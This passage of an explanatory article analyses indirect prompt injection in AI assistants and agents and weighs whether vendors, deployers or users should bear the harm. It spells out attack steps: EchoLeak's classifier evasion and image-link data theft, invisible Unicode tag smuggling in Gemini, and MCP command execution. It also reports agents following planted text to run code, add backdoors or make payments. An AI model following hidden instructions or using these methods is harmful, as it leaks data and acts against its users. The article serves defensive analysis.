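# Protecting AI systems from hidden instructions: realistic safeguards and who should be accountable

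## How hidden instructions take over an AI system, and who supplies each part

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker plants instructions in something the software will read while doing a task, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, and the software follows them as if they came from its user. These hidden instructions are often invisible to human readers, but they can also be in plain view and look like ordinary prose. The damage depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that only answers questions can give a slanted answer. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, so it can send email, run code or pay for things on the attacker's behalf.

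### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end of the text so far, and repeats. Anything the model is to take into account must be in that one sequence. In an assistant that summarises email, for example, the company that built it has written standing instructions about tone and what to keep confidential, and the user types a request. The software then fetches the emails, adds their text, and gives the model everything end to end. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls the result "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens".

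Many products put markers into the token sequence to show where the developer's text stops and the user's starts, and vendors (the companies that supply models or finished AI products) train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only a strong learned tendency to respect them. An operating system looks up a program's permissions and refuses to open a file if they are missing, but a language model has no comparable step that checks who wrote a sentence before the model acts on it. A well-trained model will ignore most instructions planted in an email most of the time, but nothing in its design guarantees that it will ignore all of them every time.

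The weakness lies in how models read, so a plain text file is enough for an attack, as Microsoft (2025) pointed out. The text can arrive through anything an outsider can influence, including the data a tool returns to an agent.

### The comparison with SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection, an attack programmers already know, misleads them. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

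Software uses a language called SQL to give commands to databases. SQL injection is possible when a website builds a command by inserting whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor typed a fragment of SQL where a name should go, the database runs it. Attackers have used this for nearly thirty years, sometimes to copy or alter a whole database. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command with a blank slot and send the visitor's text separately, as the value for that slot. The database then treats the text as a value and never as a command.

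A language model handles instructions and data in the same way, because it has only, in David C's phrase, the "next token". Developers can train a model to prefer their instructions, or label outside text as data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was, and he proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

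A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a language model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate has put hidden text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. He has no access to the recruiter's system and no authority to approve anybody, but the hidden text gets the system to use its own access and authority for him. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who authorised each request. A language model lacks that check, which is why David C adds "inherently" to the term. He advises developers to limit what a fooled system can do and to accept some residual risk, meaning the risk left once all the chosen safeguards are in place. Where an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

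David C hedges his claim with "may never" and "a good chance", and he is describing current models. He does not prove that a model with a real boundary inside is impossible. Still, companies with a commercial interest in disagreeing with him mostly do not. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) treats the attack as a form of social engineering, like phishing, and calls resisting it a hard, open problem. OpenAI's stated goal is a system as reliable as a trustworthy and security-savvy colleague. Such colleagues do get fooled now and then, so that goal is compatible with the NCSC's position. The disagreement is over how small the remaining risk can get and who has to reduce it.

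### Where the text hides

A web page or an email exists in two versions: the one on the screen, and the code from which a browser or mail program draws it. People read the first. AI systems usually get the second, or plain text extracted from it. Most hiding methods use the gap between the two:

- text in the same colour as its background (white on white is the classic case), shrunk to almost nothing, or placed off the edge of the screen or behind another element;
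- text that the page's own styling switches off, so that the browser never draws it;
- HTML comments, which are notes for programmers inside a page's code;
- image descriptions, written for people who cannot see the picture, and other metadata meant for search engines;
- Unicode characters with no visible shape (Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character);
- HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends ahead of the page itself.

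Attackers hide instructions in email as well as on the web. The security firm Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign whose messages contained a lure for the human reader and a hidden instruction for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. The firm often saw attackers use comments, invisible styled text, zero-width characters and Base64, which encodes text as a jumble of letters and digits (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Microsoft (2026) searches email for one block of invisible Unicode characters, and in doing so found phishers using them to get past filters.

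Whether hidden text reaches the model depends on the extractor, the software that turns a page into text. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six planted instructions in it. His extractors dropped the instructions in the HTML comment and the image description. The other four, including those in white text and in a block set not to display, reached the model with nothing to distinguish them from the visible text about collection days.

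Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured the effect of that flattening. They took 100 instructions that they had found on real pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, against 1.1% on the HTML code, which still contains clues that the text was invisible. The figure fell to 0.2% on the raw server response, but this overstates the improvement because about a quarter of those runs failed outright, mostly because the input was too long for the model. Whoever builds the product around the model chooses the format, which does not depend on the model's training.

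### EchoLeak, step by step

The best-documented attack on a widely used product is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's email, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found the flaw, and Ravia (2025) described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* after Microsoft had fixed it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later reconstructed the attack in *EchoLeak* from public material, without running it themselves.

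1. The attacker sends an employee an email with no attachment and no malware. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injection attempts. Aim's researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioning AI.
2. The email waits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a work question. Aim had arranged the text under many everyday office topics, so that a search on any of them was likely to bring it up. Copilot then placed the outsider's email in the same sequence as the organisation's own documents.
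3. Following the instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information in front of it and writes that information into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers. The filter missed an alternative, equally valid way of writing them. Aim used it for an image instead of a link, because a browser fetches images on its own, without a click.
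5. One barrier remained: the browser would load images only from approved domains. A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch any address that anyone passed to it. So the browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the data travelled inside the address.

The email also contained a request, on the pretext of compliance, to leave the email out of the answer, so the employee would not have seen it among the sources.

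The attack could extract anything in the model's sequence at that moment, including the chat history, any files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Nobody is known to have been harmed. Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited the flaw and that no customers were affected, though outsiders have little means of checking this. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but the exploit they describe was a researchers' demonstration against a live product. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, saw EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already familiar from a dozen products (Willison, 2025), so "first" also needs qualifying.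 According to Ravia, the new element was that the victim did not have to click anything or point the assistant at a malicious page.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, deployed the full fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip the overlooked link format and embedded images from incoming outside content and, reportedly, options to stop Copilot from drawing on external messages. A year later, Microsoft notified customers of a broader measure, a filter that quarantines emails it identifies as prompt injection before any AI system processes them. The filter is in preview from July 2026, and the notice covers organisations with two of Microsoft's higher-tier subscriptions.

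### Who supplied what

Several parties had a hand in what Copilot did with that email.

| Party | In EchoLeak | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider: trains the model and supplies it to others | OpenAI, whose GPT-4 ran inside Copilot | Train the model to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text, which lowers the odds without closing the hole |
| Application developer: builds the product around the model | Microsoft | Keep outside email away from internal documents; remove every form of outside link and image |
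| Tool supplier: runs a service that the product calls on | Microsoft again, with Teams | Refuse to fetch arbitrary addresses |
| Deployer: puts the system to use and decides what it may reach | The employer | Narrow the files within Copilot's reach, or leave Copilot off |
| User | The employee | Almost nothing: the question was an ordinary one and the answer showed no sign of trouble |
| Attacker | Aim's researchers, in the role of a criminal | Everything, but no safeguard can count on that |

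The deployer's row is surprising because, to the best of Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. An employer could have done little more than reduce the loss by giving Copilot less to read. Microsoft, by contrast, could fix the link filter and the approved list without waiting for a better model, because both were ordinary web software with ordinary mistakes. Reddy and Gujral worked out on paper which defence would have stopped which step. They expect that a strict list of permitted image sources would have stopped data from leaving unnoticed. Separating trusted from untrusted text would have stopped the model from mixing the two, but data could still have left by the same route.

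In the EchoLeak case, one company built the product, ran the tool and could repair both. In other products, separate firms do these jobs, and their interests may conflict. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages containing instructions for AI agents. These were to disclose the computer's login name, its public IP address and the agent's own instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The tool's supplier had written the injection itself, and the developer supplied no part of it. Alibaba Cloud described it as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such messages as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent disclosed data, though the company has not said whether it received any.

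### Attempts, and harm

Researchers can count planted instructions on the public web because Common Crawl, a free archive, stores billions of pages a month. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition, 1.2 billion addresses, for nearly 4,000 known phrasings and checked the matches by hand or in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. The pages were on only 285 hosts.

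Adding two further sources brought the collection to 15,387 injections, 87% of them invisible to human visitors. Only 13 of the injections aimed to steal data. The largest group tried to make AI systems produce garbage output, and thousands more came from site owners who wanted to keep their content out of AI training or detect bots filling in forms.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, a figure that is now widely cited. Google's team scanned Common Crawl, used its Gemini model to sort the matches, and had people review the results. Google gave no count of malicious pages, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of the malicious examples were crude, and many looked like the work of individuals experimenting. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold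 in the wild* reports these findings alongside those of the security firm Forcepoint. Forcepoint also found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns, but it did find the same templates on several domains, which hints at organised tooling.

Newer figures are no more alarming. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million page responses from the September 2026 crawl. She found 7,959 sites sending headers meant for AI systems, nearly all harmless pointers to other resources. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those sent pranks. Her employer, Signals Corps, sells protection for agents, so it had no reason to play the problem down. The figures cover only headers, so they aren't evidence that the total has risen or fallen since Google's scan.

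All of these scans look for familiar phrases on public web pages, so they don't cover mailboxes. They can also miss text planted on a malicious site, which can show it only to AI agents and serve everyone else a clean page. A phrase search would have missed the EchoLeak email even if somebody had posted it on the open web, because it contained no stock phrase and didn't mention AI. The counts are best read as a minimum for crude attempts. There is no comparable figure for careful attacks sent to one chosen target, and Barracuda did not report the extent of the phishing campaign it described.

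Models do not always follow hidden instructions. In the experiments by Khodayari and colleagues, they followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), and the highest rate was 8%, for small models on plain text. Those runs tested only summaries, and the models had no tools. Results from tests with agents are more worrying. The security firm Zscaler found a live site, disguised as software documentation, that tried to get coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a bogus licence key. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that when Zscaler ran its own agent against the site with 26 different models, four of them made the payment. The test ran in a sandbox, so it does not show how many real agents paid. Andrews found that three Claude models ignored her planted headers by default, but complied in 7 of 9 runs when the user's request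 told them to follow the site's directions.

In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had not seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers. Three months later, an attacker used it against Cline, a popular AI coding tool. Cline had an AI bot that sorted problem reports filed on GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays an analysis by the blog grith.ai, the attacker wrote an instruction into the title of one report, the bot carried it out, and the attacker obtained the credential for publishing new versions of Cline. On 17 February 2026 a doctored version went out. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the system, without being asked. The doctored version was downloaded about 4,000 times.

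The evidence is stronger for some links in this chain than for others. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cites GitHub's security advisory for the misused credential and the eight hours, while the connection to the bot comes from Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the bot's injection flaw. A download count also doesn't show how many people suffered lasting harm. But the doctored release was real, and it put an unwanted agent on the computers of people who had never dealt with the bot that let the attacker in.

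## The case for making vendors responsible

The employee in the EchoLeak attack and the people who installed the doctored Cline could not have prevented those attacks by being more careful. Because of cases like these, some security researchers say that vendors should build protection into their products and answer for the harm when they don't.

The usual security advice does not protect users from hidden text. Companies train staff to distrust odd links and unexpected attachments, but nobody can learn to spot characters that the screen does not display. Security teams can miss them too. The security firm FireTail (2026) warned that when an emoji contains hidden instructions, a standard log may show only the emoji. The team then has no way to explain what the AI system did next.

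Vendors can also make changes that their customers cannot. A customer cannot retrain Gemini or alter how Copilot assembles the text it gives its model. According to Aim Labs, customers' one defence against EchoLeak was to keep outside email away from Copilot with data-loss-prevention tags, which mark material that software must not process. But this made Copilot less useful, and each customer had to do it separately, whereas Microsoft's repair covered all of them at once.

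Vendors encourage customers to connect their mailboxes, calendars and company files because an assistant that can read all three is worth more. If an attacker uses that access to steal data, the customer bears most of the loss. A vendor that earns money from wider access but doesn't bear those losses will tend to push access further than it would if it had to cover them.

### The least-cost avoider

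The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out the standard version of this reasoning in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. A loss should therefore fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, regardless of moral blame. Economists now usually call this party the least-cost avoider. Knowing that it will have to pay for the harm, it will take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. For example, the owner of a building should pay for injuries from falling roof tiles, because it is cheaper to mend the roof than for every passer-by to wear a helmet.

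Applied to software, the argument turns on numbers of customers. Suppose a product has N of them. The vendor can build a safeguard once, at a cost F, and the safeguard takes away something worth d from each customer, such as a feature or some convenience. Otherwise every customer takes a precaution of their own at a cost c. If both work equally well, the vendor's safeguard is cheaper whenever

F + N·d < N·c, or, per customer, F/N + d < c.

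If a vendor has a million customers, a repair that takes $1 million of engineers' time costs one dollar per customer. The engineering bill therefore hardly matters for a popular product. It matters more whether the safeguard burdens each customer less than self-protection would. The assumption that both work equally well also overstates how well customers would protect themselves, because some will never hear of the problem. A user may have no way to guard against invisible text except to stop using the assistant.

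The cheapest-avoider test gives less guidance when nobody can prevent the harm cheaply, as with the residual risk of hidden instructions. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a different version, which places the loss on whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. A vendor knows how often its model fails and sees attacks across its whole customer base. But the deployer knows what its data is worth and whether a task needs an AI system at all, so the vendor is not always the right choice under this version. The vendor's profit supports a separate argument from fairness, that whoever gains from a risk should help pay for it, but does not make the vendor the cheapest avoider. These arguments concern where the law should place a loss, which may differ from vendors' current legal duties.

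### Gemini and the invisible calendar entry

Unicode contains a block of invisible "tag" characters that duplicate the ordinary Latin letters, digits and punctuation. They began as labels for the language of a text, according to Amazon Web Services' *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. A sentence written in them doesn't appear on screen, but many language models can read it. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the tags copy.

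In 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of FireTail tested six assistants with hidden characters. Cybersecurity News reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek let them through. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which Markopoulos wrote as vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation with the displayed title "Meeting." Gemini told the invited user that the title was "Meeting. It is optional." Markopoulos also overwrote the description, the meeting link and the organiser's identity, so that Gemini named the wrong person as the sender. The recipient did not have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read it as soon as it arrived in the calendar. A product review could carry the same kind of hidden text. Shoppers would see praise for a phone, while the shop's AI-written summary would recommend a fraudulent website.

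FireTail reported the flaw to Google on 18 September 2025 and went public after receiving a "no action" reply. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person). Google added that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interpreted this as placing responsibility on the end user.

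Google has a point about the calendar, since harm follows there only if a person believes in the false organiser or opens the bad link, and a swindler can also use a visible false name. But invisible characters make the deception harder to detect. The recipient might doubt a visible forgery, or a colleague might notice it, whereas hidden text leaves the calendar entry looking clean, and the user hears the false statement from the assistant they rely on to read it.

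The word "only" is harder to defend. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, told Google in February 2024 that hidden instructions influenced Gemini models, and Google accepted this as a valid bug. In August 2025, a month before FireTail's report, his post *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* described an attack that used invisible characters and did not depend on misleading anyone. Rehberger hid instructions in a problem report on GitHub, and Jules, a Google agent that writes code, added a backdoor to the program, compiled it and ran it. A developer who opened the steps of Jules's plan could have seen the addition, but the plan was approved automatically.

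In November 2025 he got a similar result with Antigravity, Google's new code editor, running on Gemini 3. He reported in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that invisible text in a file led the editor to download and run a program. According to Willison (2025), Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity as "known issues" that it was working to fix, so it would not pay rewards for reports of them. Google did not call the attack social engineering. By the end of February 2026 it had fixed a different Antigravity flaw, which attackers could trigger through hidden comments in a file (The Hacker News, 2026).

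Google has thus acted on particular products, but it has not publicly withdrawn its answer to FireTail. In *Scary Agent Skills*, published on Embrace The Red in February 2026, Rehberger still named Gemini among the models known to read tag characters as instructions. No later fix to the model itself is known.

He also named Claude, which complicates the comparison with rivals because FireTail had tested finished assistants, and a product can remove characters that its underlying model would obey. Rehberger showed this with Skills, instruction files that give an agent extra abilities. He hid a command in one, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, carried it out. When he repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code detected the characters and refused, though he found no such protection for Skills on claude.ai.

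*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested hidden instructions on five OpenAI and Anthropic models through the developer API. Claude Opus 4 followed instructions written in tag characters in 100% of runs when it could execute code and the prompt pointed out the hidden characters. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in tag characters, but it followed about 70% of those written in another invisible alphabet. An outsider who controls only a web page or an email usually cannot supply such hints, and without them the models complied in 0 to 11% of runs, even when they could execute code. The risk from an ordinary document is therefore much lower than the 70% and 100% rates, but developers who build on these models cannot assume that a model has the same protection through the API as in the vendor's own app.

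### MCP and the programs it starts

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and most makers of AI coding tools have adopted it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, Anthropic gave the standard to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025 but still maintained the official software kits when the dispute broke out in April 2026. Developers use these kits to build MCP into their products.

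An MCP tool comes as a program called a server, which often runs on the same computer as the AI application. The application starts the server by giving the kit a command, usually taken from a configuration file, which the kit passes to the operating system. The two programs then exchange text over STDIO, their standard input and output channels. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* objects that the kit will run any command. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after the command has run.

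An attacker can run commands on a server through an AI tool's settings, without a hidden instruction or even a language model. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI software, let anyone who could reach its settings page enter a server command without logging in. Its makers designed it for local use, but OX Security found 915 copies on the public internet, and an attacker could take over the machines running them.

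The two problems combine when an agent can edit its own configuration, as it could in the code editor Windsurf. In OX's demonstration, a developer visits a malicious website and copies a prompt that looks harmless. Windsurf then requests the same site and receives different content, which contains an instruction. The agent adds a new server to the configuration file without showing the developer the change, and Windsurf immediately starts that server, which runs the attacker's command. OX calls this attack "zero-click", although the victim has to visit a site and copy a prompt from it. OX reports that Windsurf was the only code editor in which the attack needed no further action from the user.

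OX estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 servers open to the internet and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in all. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic's kit for the Python language accounts for 73 million downloads, and two outside packages that depend on it account for 57 million and 22 million. Those figures add up to 152 million, so the download total probably counts many installations twice. A download is also not a weakness in itself, because an outsider has nothing to change if the developer writes a fixed command into the program, as the kit's makers intended. OX's practical tests are better evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live services with real users, and nine of the 11 MCP marketplaces they tried accepted a malicious test server.

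OX asked Anthropic for four changes. Flyingpenguin's list, which differs from other accounts in the first two items, is as follows:

- the kits should start only programs declared in a manifest, a fixed file listing what may run, instead of accepting any string of text as a command;
- they should block high-risk programs by default and permit only commands on an approved list;
- developers whose software builds commands from changing input should have to switch on an explicit "dangerous mode";
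- marketplaces should require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they have verified.

SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* starts its list with retiring unchecked STDIO connections and running commands in a sandbox, or sealed-off environment.

Anthropic declined. OX had contacted the company on 7 January 2026. In the reply, which flyingpenguin reproduces, Anthropic described the behaviour as an explicit part of how these servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." OX also reported Anthropic's view that checking the input is the developer's job. The only word Anthropic stated on the record was "expected", according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Anthropic later changed its security guidance to advise using STDIO connections with caution.

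Other companies responded similarly. LangChain, which supplies a widely used kit for building AI applications, said that application developers must check input from untrusted sources. The maker of Cursor, a code editor, pointed out that the user has to accept a change to the configuration file. Flyingpenguin argues that these answers show shared complacency. Its author promotes his own rival tool, and OX sells products that detect the flaw, so neither is a neutral judge. But the companies aren't neutral either, because they would have had to do the work of fixing the flaw.

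The strongest reply on the merits came from another security firm, ARMO. It argued that starting a local server is no more dangerous than running npm install, the command programmers routinely use to install other people's code. Nobody considers npm broken because it can install a malicious package, and developers know they have to be selective. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* relays this argument and accepts its technical substance, but still holds the designer partly responsible for a default that led so many products into the same mistake. The npm comparison also fits some of OX's cases better than others, since a programmer who runs an install command has chosen to run something, while the operator of an exposed LangFlow server had not chosen to let strangers run code on it.

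### Secure by design

In November 2023 the UK's NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, backed by agencies from 16 other countries. The agencies said that providers of AI components should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain and make the most secure option the default. This follows the principle of "secure by design", which means that a product's maker builds in the protection and ships it with the safe settings switched on, so that customers don't have to add them. The agencies reasoned that users, including companies that build on somebody else's AI component, often can't see enough of an AI system or lack the expertise to assess its risks.

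Google's answer to FireTail does not fit well with that part of the guidelines. Anthropic's comes closer than it seems to, because the guidelines are voluntary and also cover risks that a provider cannot remove. In those cases, the provider should tell customers what risks they are accepting and how to use the component safely. Advice to use STDIO "with caution" is a minimal warning of this kind. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have removed the risk. If it could have, the guidelines call for more than a warning.

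Professional and industry bodies have leaned towards changes at the source. Patch Day Alert reports that an AI safety group at the Cloud Security Alliance, an association that publishes security guidance, agreed with OX that the flaw is systemic. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, advised companies that deploy MCP and also recommended improvements to the protocol, which it said it was working on with Anthropic and the protocol's maintainers. Its position is milder than OX's because it leaves deployers with plenty to do.

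### What a fix at the source would cost

For the tag characters, d in the inequality is close to zero. AWS published a few lines of code that delete the whole block before text reaches a model. The deletion breaks a handful of flag emoji, including those of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters and would reach the model as plain black flags. Other vendors had already accepted this drawback. Microsoft had dealt with the trick in Copilot by August 2024, as Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) noted, a year before FireTail ran its tests. AWS called such protections fundamental to critical applications "rather than optional additions", and BGR contrasted this with Google's refusal. The contrast is weaker than it seems, because AWS was writing for customers who build their own applications and left them to install the filter.

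The attacker's next move is harder to block without damaging legitimate text. Zero-width characters can also encode a hidden message, but Graves warns that stripping all of them would damage Indic scripts and many emoji, which use some of these characters to join symbols correctly. Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* that variation selectors, another range of invisible characters, can carry any data. An attacker who loses every invisible character can still use white text on a white page. A filter in Gemini would therefore have closed one easy and unusually stealthy route without making the model any harder to confuse. That benefit is still worth breaking a few flag emoji, and it weakens Google's claim that users would be no better off.

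The case for making the vendor responsible is weaker for MCP, as OX's own best example against Anthropic shows. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, had done what Anthropic expects of developers by permitting only certain commands and removing special characters. OX got past this in one step because one of the permitted programs would run any command it received as an argument. OX concluded that filtering by individual developers is not enough. But an approved list inside Anthropic's kit would have the same weakness if it included that program, and leaving the program out would block the legitimate servers that start through it.

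A software developer commenting under the Tom's Hardware article argued that a list of permitted commands would either break launches or fail to help. An attacker who supplies both the command and the server can use a permitted command and put the malicious code in the server. This is true of marketplaces, where the victim installs the attacker's program anyway. A signed manifest would help investigators find the publisher, but it would not make the program safe. The objection is weaker for LangFlow, where the attacker had no server to offer and typed a command into a form.

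The "dangerous mode" looks like the easiest of the four changes, since OX's suggested version is a single extra setting in the developer's code. But the kit receives a finished command and has no means of checking whether a developer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a web page. It would therefore have to require the setting for every command outside a standard list. This would break existing products until their developers added the setting, and some would add it without thinking. Even so, the requirement would have given each developer a warning at the moment of the mistake, which the kit did not do.

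For several of OX's cases, the cheapest fix was to change the product built on the kit. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered customers only remote connections in its interface, but its servers also accepted requests to start local programs, and OX used that to run commands on them. Letta could refuse such requests without breaking anything it advertised. Windsurf could ask the developer before starting a newly added server, much as Cursor asks before changing the file. GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests, so careful developers could use the kit safely as it was. These companies are vendors too, so under the least-cost argument vendors still bear the burden in these cases, but often the vendor responsible is the application developer instead of Anthropic.

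OX's claim that a change to the kits would protect everyone "instantly" is also too strong. A new version of a kit helps users only after their product adopts it and they update the product. Some projects are slow to respond. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026 and did not get a direct acknowledgement until 18 March. Still, a central change can spread quickly when the maintainers want it to. The maintainers released a major revision of MCP on 28 July 2026, and all four leading kits supported it by the end of that day, according to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026).

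The main improvements Kale lists in that revision concern scaling, authorisation and user interfaces, and none restricts the launching of local programs. Kale, who builds agent systems on MCP, thinks the revision moves security enforcement further from the protocol and onto the companies that run MCP and their developers. Those developers already have a backlog of flaws to fix. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security said in November 2026 that it had found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. The five it had made public had fixes, but many of those it had disclosed privately did not yet. Matthews does not say how many of the flaws, if any, come from the way the kits start local programs, so it is unclear whether OX's changes would have prevented the backlog.

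## The case for making deployers and users responsible

A vendor can fix its product for every customer at once, but each customer decides what to connect it to. Suppose a garden centre and a hospital buy the same assistant. If the garden centre gives it a plant catalogue, a hidden instruction can do little worse than make it recommend the wrong plant. If the hospital gives it patient records and an outgoing mail account, the same instruction could make it send those records to a stranger.

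People who want deployers to answer for the harm argue that deployers have more influence over its size. The expected loss from an attack is roughly the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the harm if it does. Vendors' training and filters mostly lower the chance of success, while the harm depends on the data and tools the assistant can reach, which the deployer chooses. The deployer also knows how a leak would hurt it, whether through fines, lost business or disclosed secrets. The vendor of a general-purpose assistant has customers in every trade and can only guess. If the risk looks too high, the deployer can decide against that use altogether. David C warns that a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that cannot tolerate the residual risk, and deployers are the ones who can act on that warning.

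Holding deployers responsible also gives them a reason to limit risk. If the vendor paid for every leak, a deployer would get the whole benefit of connecting one more database but bear little of the added risk, so it would connect too many. Economists call this moral hazard. The vendor would have to raise its prices to cover its losses, and unless it could tell careful customers from careless ones, a garden centre would end up paying for leaks at a hospital.

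The same reasoning can apply to individuals who install tools and grant permissions themselves. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026 in a dispute over its desktop app.

### The calendar event that ran a program

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, accepts extensions, which package MCP servers so that users can install them in one click. Unlike the browser extensions they resemble, Claude's extensions run outside any sandbox with the user's permissions, so they can read the user's files, run commands and use stored passwords. The security firm Koi Security had already pointed this out in November 2025, when it reported flaws in three extensions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

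On 9 February 2026 the browser-security firm LayerX published an attack that used this access. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a computer with both a Google Calendar connection and Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands. The attacker places an event in the user's calendar with undisguised text asking for some code to be downloaded and run. When the user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude treats the event as a task and uses Desktop Commander to run the attacker's code without asking for confirmation.

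LayerX said the flaw exposed more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, and Roy Paz, its principal security researcher, gave it the maximum severity score of 10. Both numbers probably overstate the danger. The attack needs both a source of outside text and a tool that runs commands, and LayerX did not count the users who had installed both. *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, an analysis by another security vendor, Geordie AI, compares the flaw with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that also scored 10 and let attackers run code without any human involvement. But in this case the user had to switch on the calendar connection, install the command tool, grant permissions to both and then make a vague request. Geordie AI estimated the severity at 7.6 to 8.0, which is still serious.

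Anthropic declined to change anything, much as it did in the dispute over MCP's software kits. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes Anthropic's reply to LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model is the set of attacks that a product's makers commit to defending against. Anthropic called the feature a local development tool and said that users choose which servers to run and what they may do. A spokesperson added that the victim must have intentionally installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". LayerX's report does not mention such a setting and presents the missing confirmation as Claude's own behaviour.

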